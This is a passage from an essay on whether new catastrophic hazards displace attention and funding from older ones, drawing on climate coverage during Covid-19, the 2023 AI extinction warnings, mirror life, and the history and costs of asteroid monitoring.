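### Insensitivity to the number of lives

People may also misjudge how to divide a budget because they respond weakly to the size of a loss. In the third of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants rated the impact of AI's existential risks about as high as that of its immediate risks, though existential risks could end humanity and the immediate ones include bias and job losses. This is partly because the scale stops at 10, so a person who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction at most one point higher.

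*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* asked for probabilities instead, which avoids that ceiling. The blog Ethical Psychology reproduces a summary of its six studies, which had 2,541 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but people thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority.

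One of the six studies, run in January 2023 with 1,000 American participants, was designed to make the scale of extinction more vivid. Some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and stated the lowest probability at which reducing that risk should be the top priority. Then all participants answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone on Earth.

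Someone who cared only about expected deaths would give humanity top priority at about 1/8,000 of the probability they required for the city, because the world's population of about 8 billion is about 8,000 times the city's. Even if they required certainty for the city, their threshold for humanity would be 0.0125%. People typically gave 30%, which is 2,400 times as high.

This gap doesn't prove that people ignore numbers. Making extinction the top priority is a demanding standard, and a person may reasonably think that poverty or disease, which kill people every year, should come before a danger that will probably never arrive. Participants did think that society should spend much more on preventing extinction. The 5% estimate is also unreliable, because the public's answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. But according to the summary, reasoned arguments did little to change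 how people ranked extinction against other problems.

Insensitivity to scale could either raise or lower concern about a speculative hazard. If people respond to a hazard being on the list and hardly notice its size, a remote danger could get nearly as much concern as a likely one. But if they require a high probability before they act, as in these studies, they would give a hazard like extraterrestrial contact almost no concern or money, and it would take little of either from AI.

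### Testing the effect of an added hazard

None of these experiments tested whether adding an unrelated speculative hazard to a list changes how much money or time people give to AI risk. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Participants in one group could each divide a real $100 donation among work on AI risk, pandemics and nuclear war, and an ordinary charity. A second group would have the same choices plus a programme to monitor for extraterrestrial contact.

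Including the ordinary charity let the researchers see whether money for the new programme came from AI or from giving unrelated to catastrophes. Without it, every dollar for the programme would have had to come from the other three hazards, and the results would have shown displacement whatever people felt.

Two more groups would help to explain any fall in donations for reducing AI risk. One would see supervolcanoes as the fourth hazard instead of extraterrestrial contact, to show whether people react to the strangeness of extraterrestrial contact or just to a longer list. The other would read about extraterrestrial contact but could not donate to work on it. If that group gave less to AI risk, the cause would be a shift in concern, because no new programme would be competing for the money.

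The number of participants needed would depend on the smallest effect the researchers wanted to detect. If the amounts people give to AI have a standard deviation of $20, the researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $33 to $25. An equal split would produce that fall if nobody gave to the ordinary charity. To have the same chance of detecting a fall of $1, they would need about 6,300 people in each group. With 1,200 in each group, roughly the size of Hoes and Gilardi's largest study, they would have that chance of detecting a fall of about $2.30.

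Officials' time needs a separate test, with people who do such work. Researchers could give policy analysts one day to prepare advice on several hazards, add contact to the list for half of them, and record how many hours each analyst spends on AI. Displacement is more likely here than with donations, because donors can increase their total giving while the analysts' time is fixed. The researchers should repeat the exercise a few weeks later, since a new subject may take a lot of time at first and much less once the analysts have read the basic material.

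## What happened to attention when new hazards arrived

The pandemic, the 2023 warnings that AI could cause human extinction, and the 2024 warning about "mirror life" each gave people a new worry in addition to those they already had. Unlike the scenarios in an experiment, real hazards reach ministers and foundation boards as well as survey participants. But other events of the same period may explain any change in attention that followed.

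### Coverage of climate change during the pandemic

Climate change was getting unusual attention just before Covid-19 arrived. Web searches for it reached their highest level in years after Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations in September 2019, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020). In January 2020, while fires burned across Australia, news outlets ran nearly twice as many climate stories as a year earlier.

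That count comes from the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2020), which tracked 120 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 54 countries. The observatory's *MECCO MONTHLY SUMMARIES* (2020) reported that coverage in April 2020 was 59% lower than in January and 40% lower than in April 2019. The comparison with January exaggerates the pandemic's effect, because January was the peak and coverage would probably have fallen anyway once the fires went out.

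Coverage of climate change over the whole of 2020 was 23% lower than in 2019 but higher than in any year from 2004, when the count began, to 2018. It then rose by 55% in 2021, to 19% above the 2019 level, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory (2021). Total coverage for 2020 and 2021 was therefore only about 2% below two years at the 2019 level.

The fall on social media was steeper. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) analysed all the links that Facebook users in the United States shared between August 2019 and December 2020. The median daily share of links that mentioned climate change or global warming was 0.25% until 23 March 2020, and 0.05% from then until early August.

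A topic's share can fall even if nobody loses interest in it. If people post a million links a day, 2,500 of them about climate change, and then start posting two million because they are stuck at home, the climate share halves even though the number of climate links stays the same. Spisak and colleagues checked for this and found that the number of climate links had fallen too. The number recovered for a while in the autumn, during a record wildfire season in the western states, and then dropped again.

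British Twitter users also mentioned climate change less often after COVID-19 arrived. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues collected about 124 million tweets sent from the UK for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021). The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of tweets in the year before March 2020 and in 0.064% over the following months. Yet British newspapers printed more about climate change in 2020 than in any earlier year.

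Search data are mixed on whether the COVID-19 pandemic reduced interest in environmental issues. The University of Colorado Boulder reported that searches on these issues had fallen to new lows by the summer of 2020. But *COVID-19 Changes Public Awareness about Food Sustainability and Dietary Patterns* cites an analysis by Rousseau and Deschacht of searches in 20 European countries, which found that the pandemic had no effect on interest in climate change. The two findings may differ because they used different baselines, since almost any later month looks low compared with September 2019. In the paper's own results, interest in sustainability was higher after the pandemic began than before it, but lower than the earlier growth would have predicted, so whether it counts as a gain or a loss also depends on the baseline.

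### Concern about climate change during the pandemic

People can stop talking about a hazard and still worry about it. To find out whether they still worried, researchers need to question the same people before and during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues did this in Britain, as did Beiser-McGrath (2022) in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) did it in Norway in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*.

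| | Evensen and colleagues | Beiser-McGrath | Gregersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,858 people, UK | Up to 65,834 responses, UK | 7,998 people, Norway |
| Before | April 2019 | November 2019 | January 2020 |
| During | June 2020 | June 2020 | January 2021 |
| Question | How serious is climate change? | Environment or economy first? Which issue matters most? | How worried are you about climate change? |
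| Result | No change on three of four measures; a fall of 0.10 on a 5-point scale on the fourth | A fall of about 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 10; about 1 percentage point fewer named climate or environment | A small fall (average of all respondents from 3.48 to 3.39 out of 5) |

The two British studies end on the same date but have opposite main findings. One reason may be that Evensen and colleagues started in April 2019, before interest surged that autumn, while Beiser-McGrath started in November, when the surge was under way. If concern rose during 2019 and then fell back, only Beiser-McGrath's study would show the fall.

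The questions also differed. A person can rate climate change as very serious without rating anything else lower, but Beiser-McGrath asked people to choose between issues. Somebody who named Covid-19 as the most important issue in June 2020 could not also name climate change, however worried they still were about it. In Evensen and colleagues' survey that same month, 55% of people thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose Covid-19. The British results are compatible if people kept worrying about the climate but gave it lower priority, and that lower priority would matter more than the continued worry to anyone who depends on a budget.

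Beiser-McGrath attributes the change to financial concerns rather than fear of the virus. Support for putting the environment first fell sharply among people who had not worried about the cost of living before the pandemic but did by June. It rose among people who were unemployed both before and during the outbreak. He compares this pattern to loss aversion, because the people who turned towards the economy were mostly those with something to lose. His method assumes that nothing else changed people's views over those seven months, which is a strong assumption because the first survey took place during a general election campaign. If he is right, though, the finding applies only to hazards that cost people income, and news about a danger that has not happened would not have this effect.

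The Norwegian study allows a more direct test of the finite pool of worry. If fear of the virus had used up people's capacity for concern, climate worry should have fallen most among those most afraid of infection. Gregersen and colleagues found no such link among the 2,065 people who answered both sets of questions. People who worried more about infection were, if anything, slightly more worried about the climate. Climate worry fell clearly only among people born before 1980, although younger people were about as worried about the virus. The test is limited because the survey asked about infection only once, ten months into the outbreak, and did not ask about lost work or isolation, which may have bothered Norwegians more.

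Sisco and colleagues measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about Covid-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. Tweets and news about climate change and terrorism became rarer, while those about unemployment and the economy became more common, so a new hazard can bring attention to problems that people connect with it.

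The main evidence on the other side comes from Twitter. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that on days with more Covid-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. The study used nearly 19 million tweets, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). A later analysis of nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found the same pattern after controlling for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and political events. The pattern was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

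The tone of tweets is weaker evidence about worry than a panel survey, because the people tweeting may change over time. Suppose the most anxious climate campaigners spent the spring of 2020 posting about hospitals, while energy analysts kept posting about wind farms. The average climate tweet would become calmer even if no one had become less afraid. Spisak and colleagues point out that surveys can also mislead, because people may claim to be concerned when it sounds good. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

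The pandemic reduced how much people read, wrote and shared about climate change, but reduced how much they worried about it only slightly, if at all. It's less certain that concern about other hazards would be as stable. Earlier research found that concern about the climate fell after the 2008 recession, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Most people have known about AI risk for only a few years, so their concern about it may be easier to displace.

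### The AI extinction warnings of 2023

Talk of extinction by AI moved from specialist circles to front pages in about ten weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced systems. In early May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed.

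Critics soon complained that the warnings were a distraction. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, called them a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". An editorial in *Nature* argued that such talk suited technology companies and hindered regulation of the harm AI was already causing.

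Unlike most critics, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar explained how the distraction worked, in an essay in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention as well as finite money, and that people take cues from one another about what to attend to. Public debate therefore tends to gather around a few subjects, and declaring everything a priority does not help. Unlike those critics, they feared that AI extinction would draw attention from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises, rather than from other harms caused by AI.

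The usual reply was that society can worry about more than one thing at once, but those who gave it rarely offered evidence either. Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the camp that worries about extinction, looked for evidence in late 2023.

He began with policy. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which would be surprising if concern about extinction had crowded out present harms. Buolamwini herself called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' account better, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers gave a fair reason, that existing international processes and national governments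 were better placed to handle the other harms, but the delegates still spent less time on those harms.

Grunewald then used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations, after controlling for general interest in AI. He could not distinguish the effect from zero for ten of them. The effect was positive for two of the other four and negative for two.

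| Search topic | Effect of a 1-standard-deviation rise in interest in extinction by AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender (critic of AI companies) | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Searches for "copyright" are a poor measure, since most people who make them are not thinking about AI. The method also works only if no hidden factor affects both kinds of interest, and Grunewald accepts that some factors probably do. For example, a public argument between Bender and somebody who fears extinction would raise searches for both.

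Critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after spring 2023 as they had before. Their organisations also kept raising money. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, a similar organisation, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on present harms.

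All these figures rose during a boom in public interest that began with ChatGPT. The critics might have received a larger share of that interest if extinction had never made the news, and the rise in these figures doesn't rule that out. Grunewald does provide good evidence against the stronger claim that work on present harms shrank, but he covered less than a year, and foundations can take that long to change their plans.

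Later events mostly support him. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent distraction in individual readers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction. He distinguished individual opinion from competition between groups that lobby governments, and thought distraction had not appeared among those groups either, because the two camps had often benefited from each other's work. Funding has also continued. In October 2025 ten foundations, several of them from the 2023 group, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme focused on subjects such as jobs, education and democracy. That is about $100 million a year, compared with the roughly $450 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. Both sums are much larger than before the warnings, though safety funding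 has grown to several times the other.

A single decision can also set back both causes. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, he removed its sections on bias and on dangerous capabilities. Some people who worry about extinction now make the distraction complaint in reverse. They say that officials who dislike rules about bias have come to distrust anything with "safety" in its name, and that this makes it harder to get attention for the larger risk.

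None of this tests the *Noema* essay's claim. Grunewald looked at other harms from AI, and a reader who learns that AI might escape control has an obvious reason to ask what else is wrong with it, but no similar reason to think about nuclear war. The best evidence for the essay's claim is the shift of careers and staff towards AI, at 80,000 Hours and elsewhere, but progress in AI may have persuaded those people more than the publicity did.

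Grunewald came to doubt that the argument about distraction was worth having. People who think the chance of extinction is negligible will regard any attention to it as waste, even if it takes nothing from other work, while those who put the chance at 10% will think a good deal of distraction is justified. He would prefer the two camps to argue about how large the risks are. That seems right for AI, where people disagree so widely about the probability, but a funder who has settled on a probability still needs to know what a new programme would take from the old ones.

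### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably couldn't infect it. If it found enough food it could digest, it might spread through soil and water with nothing to stop it.

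Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought making one was at least a decade away. The group included two Nobel laureates, and some of its members had once hoped to build mirror cells themselves. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

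Mirror life is a speculative hazard, but the scientists who warned about it described a mechanism that specialists could check piece by piece. Immunologists could judge whether a mirror bacterium would escape immune detection, and ecologists whether it would find enough to eat. The proposed remedy would also disrupt little research, because few laboratories were working towards mirror cells and none had come close.

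Coefficient Giving helped fund the work on mirror life. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit, has since organised much of the discussion. At meetings in California and Paris in 2025, scientists debated what to prohibit. A UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium. The recommendation is not binding, but it came unusually quickly for a hazard that hardly anyone had heard of a year earlier.

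Coefficient Giving's budgets show no sign that work on mirror life took money from other work, since its grants for biosecurity and for AI were both growing fast. But researchers' time can shift between subjects even when funding for all of them grows. The 38 scientists included well-known biosecurity specialists such as Tom Inglesby and Kevin Esvelt, who also work on pandemics and on whether AI could help someone make a pathogen. Any time they spent on mirror life was unavailable for those subjects. Nobody has published a count of these hours. A researcher could start by comparing what the biologists in the group published, and which committees they sat on, in the two years before the warning and the two years after it.

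Other biosecurity work may also have benefited. Good masks and air filters stop particles regardless of the handedness of their molecules, so mirror life strengthens the case for equipment that would also help in an ordinary pandemic. It does little to support investment in existing vaccines, which would probably not work against mirror organisms.

### Why some new hazards cost the others more

The pandemic produced much better evidence of displacement than AI or mirror life did, because researchers could compare days with many infections to days with few, and could question the same people twice. For AI and mirror life, they mostly have yearly totals that were already rising. If funding for an old hazard grows from $100 million to $150 million after a new one appears, the new hazard may have drawn away another $50 million, or it may have attracted donors who gave to both.

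The cases suggest that a new hazard is likely to take the most attention from an old one when both need the same people. Covid-19, for example, seems to have drawn researchers away from other catastrophes. Work on mirror life draws on a far smaller group, but that group is small enough for a few absences to matter.

Concerns about different harms compete less when they share remedies. Outside audits, legal liability and testing before release can all help against both biased AI and dangerous AI, though the best version of each rule may differ between the two. This helps explain why a single executive order could satisfy people who disagreed about which harm mattered more. A conference with four sessions, by contrast, can add a session on one subject only by giving fewer to the others.

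The effect of a new hazard also depends on how long it holds attention. Media coverage of climate change recovered within a year or so, and a minister who read about floods in 2021 instead of 2020 lost little. A short interruption does more damage if a decision is due during it. Governments postponed the United Nations climate conference planned for November 2020 by a year, though they did so because of restrictions on travel and meetings, not a loss of interest. A few weeks of headlines, such as those about UFO reports in 2026, should therefore take less attention from other hazards than a new monthly committee that needs the same officials.

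## The record of asteroid monitoring

Asteroid surveys are the best-tested example of monitoring for a rare catastrophe. Astronomers have run them for decades, with a numerical target and public alerts, and a method of deflecting asteroids has worked once in space.

### How the surveys came to be funded

Until the 1990s, astronomers who wanted money to look for dangerous asteroids complained of a "giggle factor". The subject gained credibility in July 1994, when pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks about as wide as the Earth. In 1998, as Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* recounts, Congress required NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids about a kilometre or more across, which could cause global devastation. Astronomers call this the Spaceguard goal, after a warning system in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

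In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, because an impact by one of these could devastate a region. But for the next five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel, according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. The White House proposed a fivefold increase in 2010, and the budget eventually reached $150 million, 40 times its 2009 level.

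NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. By April 2025 it had found about 45% of the objects 140 metres or larger, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

Britain did much less. After a House of Lords debate in 1999, a taskforce made recommendations, most of which the government ignored. Officials considered adding asteroids to the national risk assessment between 2019 and 2021 but left them out, apparently because the scenario had a probability of only 1 in 200,000. Edward Baker of the UK Space Agency gave this account in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Asteroids and planetary defence* (2025). He had noticed that Britain had no system for passing on asteroid alerts, and his team built one within its existing budget.

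### From a moving dot to a probability

A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in a night, and software picks out any point of light that has moved against the stars. The observatory sends the positions to the Minor Planet Center, an international clearing house, so that other observatories can look for the object on later nights.

Analysts at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then calculate an orbit. A few nights of observations cover only a short piece of the asteroid's path, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. The analysts project these orbits forward to the date of the asteroid's close approach to the Earth, when its possible positions form a long, thin region. The chance of an impact is the share of that region that the Earth covers, with more weight on the orbits that fit best.

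Suppose the region where an asteroid might pass is a line 1.28 million kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth, about 12,800 kilometres wide, lies on it. The chance of an impact is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If they then shorten it to 100,000 kilometres, the chance should drop to zero in about three cases out of four and rise to 12.8% in the others. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes this rise and sudden fall as common, so a growing probability is no reason to think astronomers have made a mistake.

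Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is. The scale combines the chance of an impact with its energy in a whole number from 0 to 10. Level 0 means the danger is negligible, and level 1 covers routine discoveries. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen.

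Two international groups respond to asteroid threats at agreed thresholds. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, issues an alert when the chance of an impact passes 1%. If the asteroid is also wider than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group starts planning missions to inspect or deflect it. The group presents its plans to a United Nations committee, and governments decide what to do.

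### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. NASA was concerned about it within days, CBS News reports, and the warning network issued its alert on 29 January 2025. Astronomers estimated that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres wide and would release 7.7 megatons of energy if it struck, according to Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032*. It reached level 3 on the Torino scale.

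BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025) lists most of the estimates that followed. The last figure in the table comes from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 |
|---|---|
| When NASA first publicised it | 1.2% |
| Later estimates, before the peak | 2.3%, then 2.6% |
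| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

Smithsonian magazine's *Chance of Asteroid Strike in 2032 Drops Sharply After Record-Setting Rise* reports that the 3.1% chance of impact was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate fell by a factor of more than 700 in six days because of further telescope observations, not a change in the asteroid's course.

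The alert was not a failure. If the calculations are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 3% chance of hitting Earth will miss. But one asteroid isn't enough to test the calculations at that level of risk, and astronomers have had no others like it to compare.

Waiting was the right response because more observations cost little and nearly eight years remained before the possible impact. The choice would have been harder if the chance of impact had still been 3% a few months later, when the asteroid became too faint to observe until 2028. Governments would then have had to either start building a spacecraft they would probably not need, or wait until 2028 and have only four years to build and fly one.

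Better telescopes will produce more alerts like this. Chris Lintott, an Oxford astronomer, told the MPs that there may soon always be some newly discovered asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting us, and that astronomers need a better way to talk about it. A misunderstanding at the hearing illustrated this need. Lintott said that objects five or six metres wide hit the Earth about every five years, mostly over the ocean, and minutes later the committee's chair repeated this as a "city-killer" every five years. Asteroids that could destroy a city are about ten times as wide, and Lintott said they hit once every few hundred to few thousand years.

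### How much of the risk is left

Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed. If a survey sees 100 asteroids of a given size in one part of the sky and 45 were already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 45% complete. The real figure may be lower, since some asteroids are hard for every telescope to see.

| Width | Possible damage | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilometre or more | Global devastation | Over 90% |
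| 140 metres or more | Devastation of a region | About 45% (April 2025) |
| 50 to 60 metres | Destruction of a city | A small minority |

According to Dagle's *NASA’s Planetary Defense Telescope (NEOSM) is Too Important to Cut*, an appeal from an advocacy group, surveys had located nearly all of the roughly 1,000 hazardous asteroids wider than a kilometre by 2010. Astronomers still detect some smaller asteroids late. In July 2019 they discovered one between 60 and 130 metres wide on the day it passed inside the Moon's orbit, and in 2020 they found another, between 50 and 200 metres wide, after it had passed.

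Finding an asteroid lowers the estimated risk of an impact, even though it doesn't change the asteroid's path, because astronomers can then check whether it will hit the Earth. None of the large asteroids found so far will do so in the next century, so the remaining risk over that period comes from those not yet found. If these are as likely to hit the Earth as the others seemed before they were found, finding 95% of a group removes 95% of the estimated risk from it.

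NASA's figures, which a witness quoted to the MPs, imply a globally devastating impact about once every 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a 1 in 120,000 chance for asteroids wider than a kilometre, which is 24 times lower. The ratio is rough because the two numbers come from different sources, but it fits a catalogue that is about 96% complete. If such an impact would kill a tenth of humanity, the surveys have cut the expected loss from about 1,600 deaths a year to about 70. The surveys have so far removed a little under half of the risk from asteroids of 140 metres or more.

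The large reduction was also cheap. Finding nearly all the largest asteroids cost about $50 million, assuming NASA spent $4 million a year for the 12 years from 1998 to 2010.

### What a new telescope would add

NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids by their heat. It should find many that approach from near the Sun's direction, where ordinary telescopes have a blind spot. Its expected cost has risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. Its official launch date has slipped from 2026 to 2028, though NASA has said it could launch in 2027.

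Whether it is worth that much depends on how much risk it can still remove. At Coefficient Giving's 2013 figure of 91 expected deaths a year, removing all of the risk for 30 years would cost roughly $590,000 per death averted. That is far below the $10 million per death that Shulman and Thornley consider reasonable for the American government to spend, but far more than a charity needs to save a life by preventing malaria.

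This estimate leaves out future generations and the cost of deflection, and it credits NEO Surveyor with discoveries that others will make. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, should find 70 to 80% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than about 150 metres within ten years. If Rubin raises the share found from 45% to 75% and NEO Surveyor then raises it to 90%, NEO Surveyor contributes 15 of the 55 percentage points now missing, or about 27% of the remaining risk. The cost per death averted then rises to about $2.1 million. If only half of the dangerous asteroids could be deflected in time, that cost would double. NEO Surveyor would still pass the government's test, but by a factor of about two instead of 17.

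### The planetary defence budget

NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists a planetary defence budget of $296.7 million for the 2024 fiscal year, about twice what it had been two years earlier. NEO Surveyor accounted for $255.7 million of this. The other $41 million is close to the $40 million a year that The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* gives for ground-based observations.

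In May 2025 the White House proposed to cut NASA's science budget by 47% but to increase planetary defence by $7.5 million, to $304.2 million. This would have raised planetary defence from 11% to 16% of spending on planetary science. Little of the cut to other planetary science was displacement, since the increase accounts for less than 1% of the $880.5 million that the rest of the division was due to lose. Artvoice's *Asteroids Aren’t New — But NASA’s Budget Crisis Is* (2026), an opinion piece, counts NEO Surveyor among the programmes due to be cut, but NASA's own figures contradict this.

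Congress rejected nearly all of those cuts in January 2026 (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). In April the White House again asked to cut NASA's science budget by almost half. A House bill for fiscal year 2027 includes $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, enough to keep its launch on schedule, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). A Senate bill released on 12 November would raise NASA's science budget by 2.5%. In *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026*, the Planetary Society (2026) expects the new Congress to make the final decision in 2027. NASA (2026) reported in October that NEO Surveyor's sunshade was ready.

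In May 2025 one full-time civil servant, with help from one contractor, oversaw the office that runs the programme. The inspector general regards this low staffing as a weakness, since nobody has had time to write a detailed long-term plan. But it also shows that a monitoring programme can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and still take very little time from officials who might otherwise work on other catastrophes.

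### Why this monitoring was worthwhile

Astronomers can count the population of large asteroids, so even when a search finds no threat, they can say what share they have checked and how much of the risk they have ruled out. People searching for alien probes could not give such a percentage, because nobody knows how many probes there might be, if any.

Astronomers also have a physical model they trust. They can use the law of gravity to calculate the date and probability of a possible impact from a handful of observed positions, and independent teams in Europe and America can check each other's results. The model has limits because the pull of the planets and the pressure of sunlight slowly alter an asteroid's path, so astronomers have to keep observing the objects they have already found.

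False alarms about asteroids do little harm because repeat observations are cheap and quick. After an alert, people can point more telescopes at the asteroid for a few weeks before deciding whether to pay for protection or ignore the warning. Publishing the data also helps, because any observatory can then join in.

Finally, people could respond to a real threat by evacuating the area if the asteroid is small and discovered late, or perhaps by using a spacecraft to push a larger one off course. NASA's DART mission tested deflection in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Dimorphos regularly passes in front of its companion and blocks some of its light, so astronomers on the ground could time the orbit before and after the crash. The crash changed the orbital period by 32 minutes, and NASA's minimum for success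 was 73 seconds.

Deflecting one asteroid doesn't show that the method would work on every kind. How far an asteroid moves depends on what it is made of, and a European spacecraft, Hera, is due to reach Dimorphos in 2026 to examine the damage. No deflection spacecraft is ready to launch. "We don't have another DART just lying around," said Nancy Chabot, who led the mission for Johns Hopkins. Lintott thinks a deflection would take five to ten years from the first warning, so early discovery is much more valuable.

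### Does money follow what is measurable?

Asteroids may attract money because astronomers can count them, rather than because they are among the greatest dangers. Donors neglected volcanoes, even though a catastrophic eruption was up to 1,000 times as likely as a catastrophic impact by Berger's 2014 figures. NASA's spending of $300 million a year works out to about $360 billion per percentage point of the remaining risk from kilometre-wide asteroids. Philanthropists spend $211 million per percentage point of catastrophic risk from AI, based on the superforecasters' figures.

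That comparison is unfair to the surveys. The remaining risk is low partly because they succeeded, and most of the money now goes towards finding smaller asteroids. But even using the risk from before the surveys began, the figure would be $15 billion per point, about 70 times as much as for AI.

One of the MPs asked why an unlikely hazard should get money that could go to climate research. Lintott answered that asteroid work develops computing methods and laboratories that other fields can use. Sarah Crowther, a planetary scientist at Manchester, compared it to home insurance, which costs little next to what people could lose. Neither answer is very strong, because research on almost any hazard has useful by-products, and whether insurance is worth buying depends on its price. For asteroids, that price has risen from a few million dollars a year to a few hundred million.

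Measurement makes each dollar more useful, because NASA knows what its money has achieved and can stop paying when the job is done. In 2025 it planned for its planetary defence budget to fall from $346.3 million in fiscal year 2027 to $81 million in 2028, once most of the spending on NEO Surveyor was over. But being measurable did not guarantee funding, since asteroids were just as easy to count in the years when the search got less than $4 million.

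This reply is a strong justification for searching for the largest asteroids, but a weaker one for current spending. It does not show that the hazards hardest to measure deserve less. The early asteroid surveys suggest that measuring a neglected hazard can sometimes cost only a few million dollars a year.

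## Monitoring and planning for extraterrestrial contact

Nobody has confirmed any sign of an extraterrestrial civilisation, so people who watch for them have no known population to count and no tested response, whereas astronomers who track asteroids have both. What the watchers could detect, and how anyone could respond, would depend on the form of contact.

| Form of contact | What people could observe | What they could do |
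|---|---|---|
| Signal from a distant star | Radio transmissions, laser flashes, industrial pollution in a planet's atmosphere | Check it with other telescopes, study it, decide whether to reply |
| Object in the solar system | An odd path or surface, transmissions, acceleration that gravity and escaping gas can't explain | Point more telescopes at it, or visit it if a spacecraft is close enough |
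| Craft near the Earth | Radar tracks, images, recovered material | Compare sensors, warn pilots, and probably little else if it were hostile |

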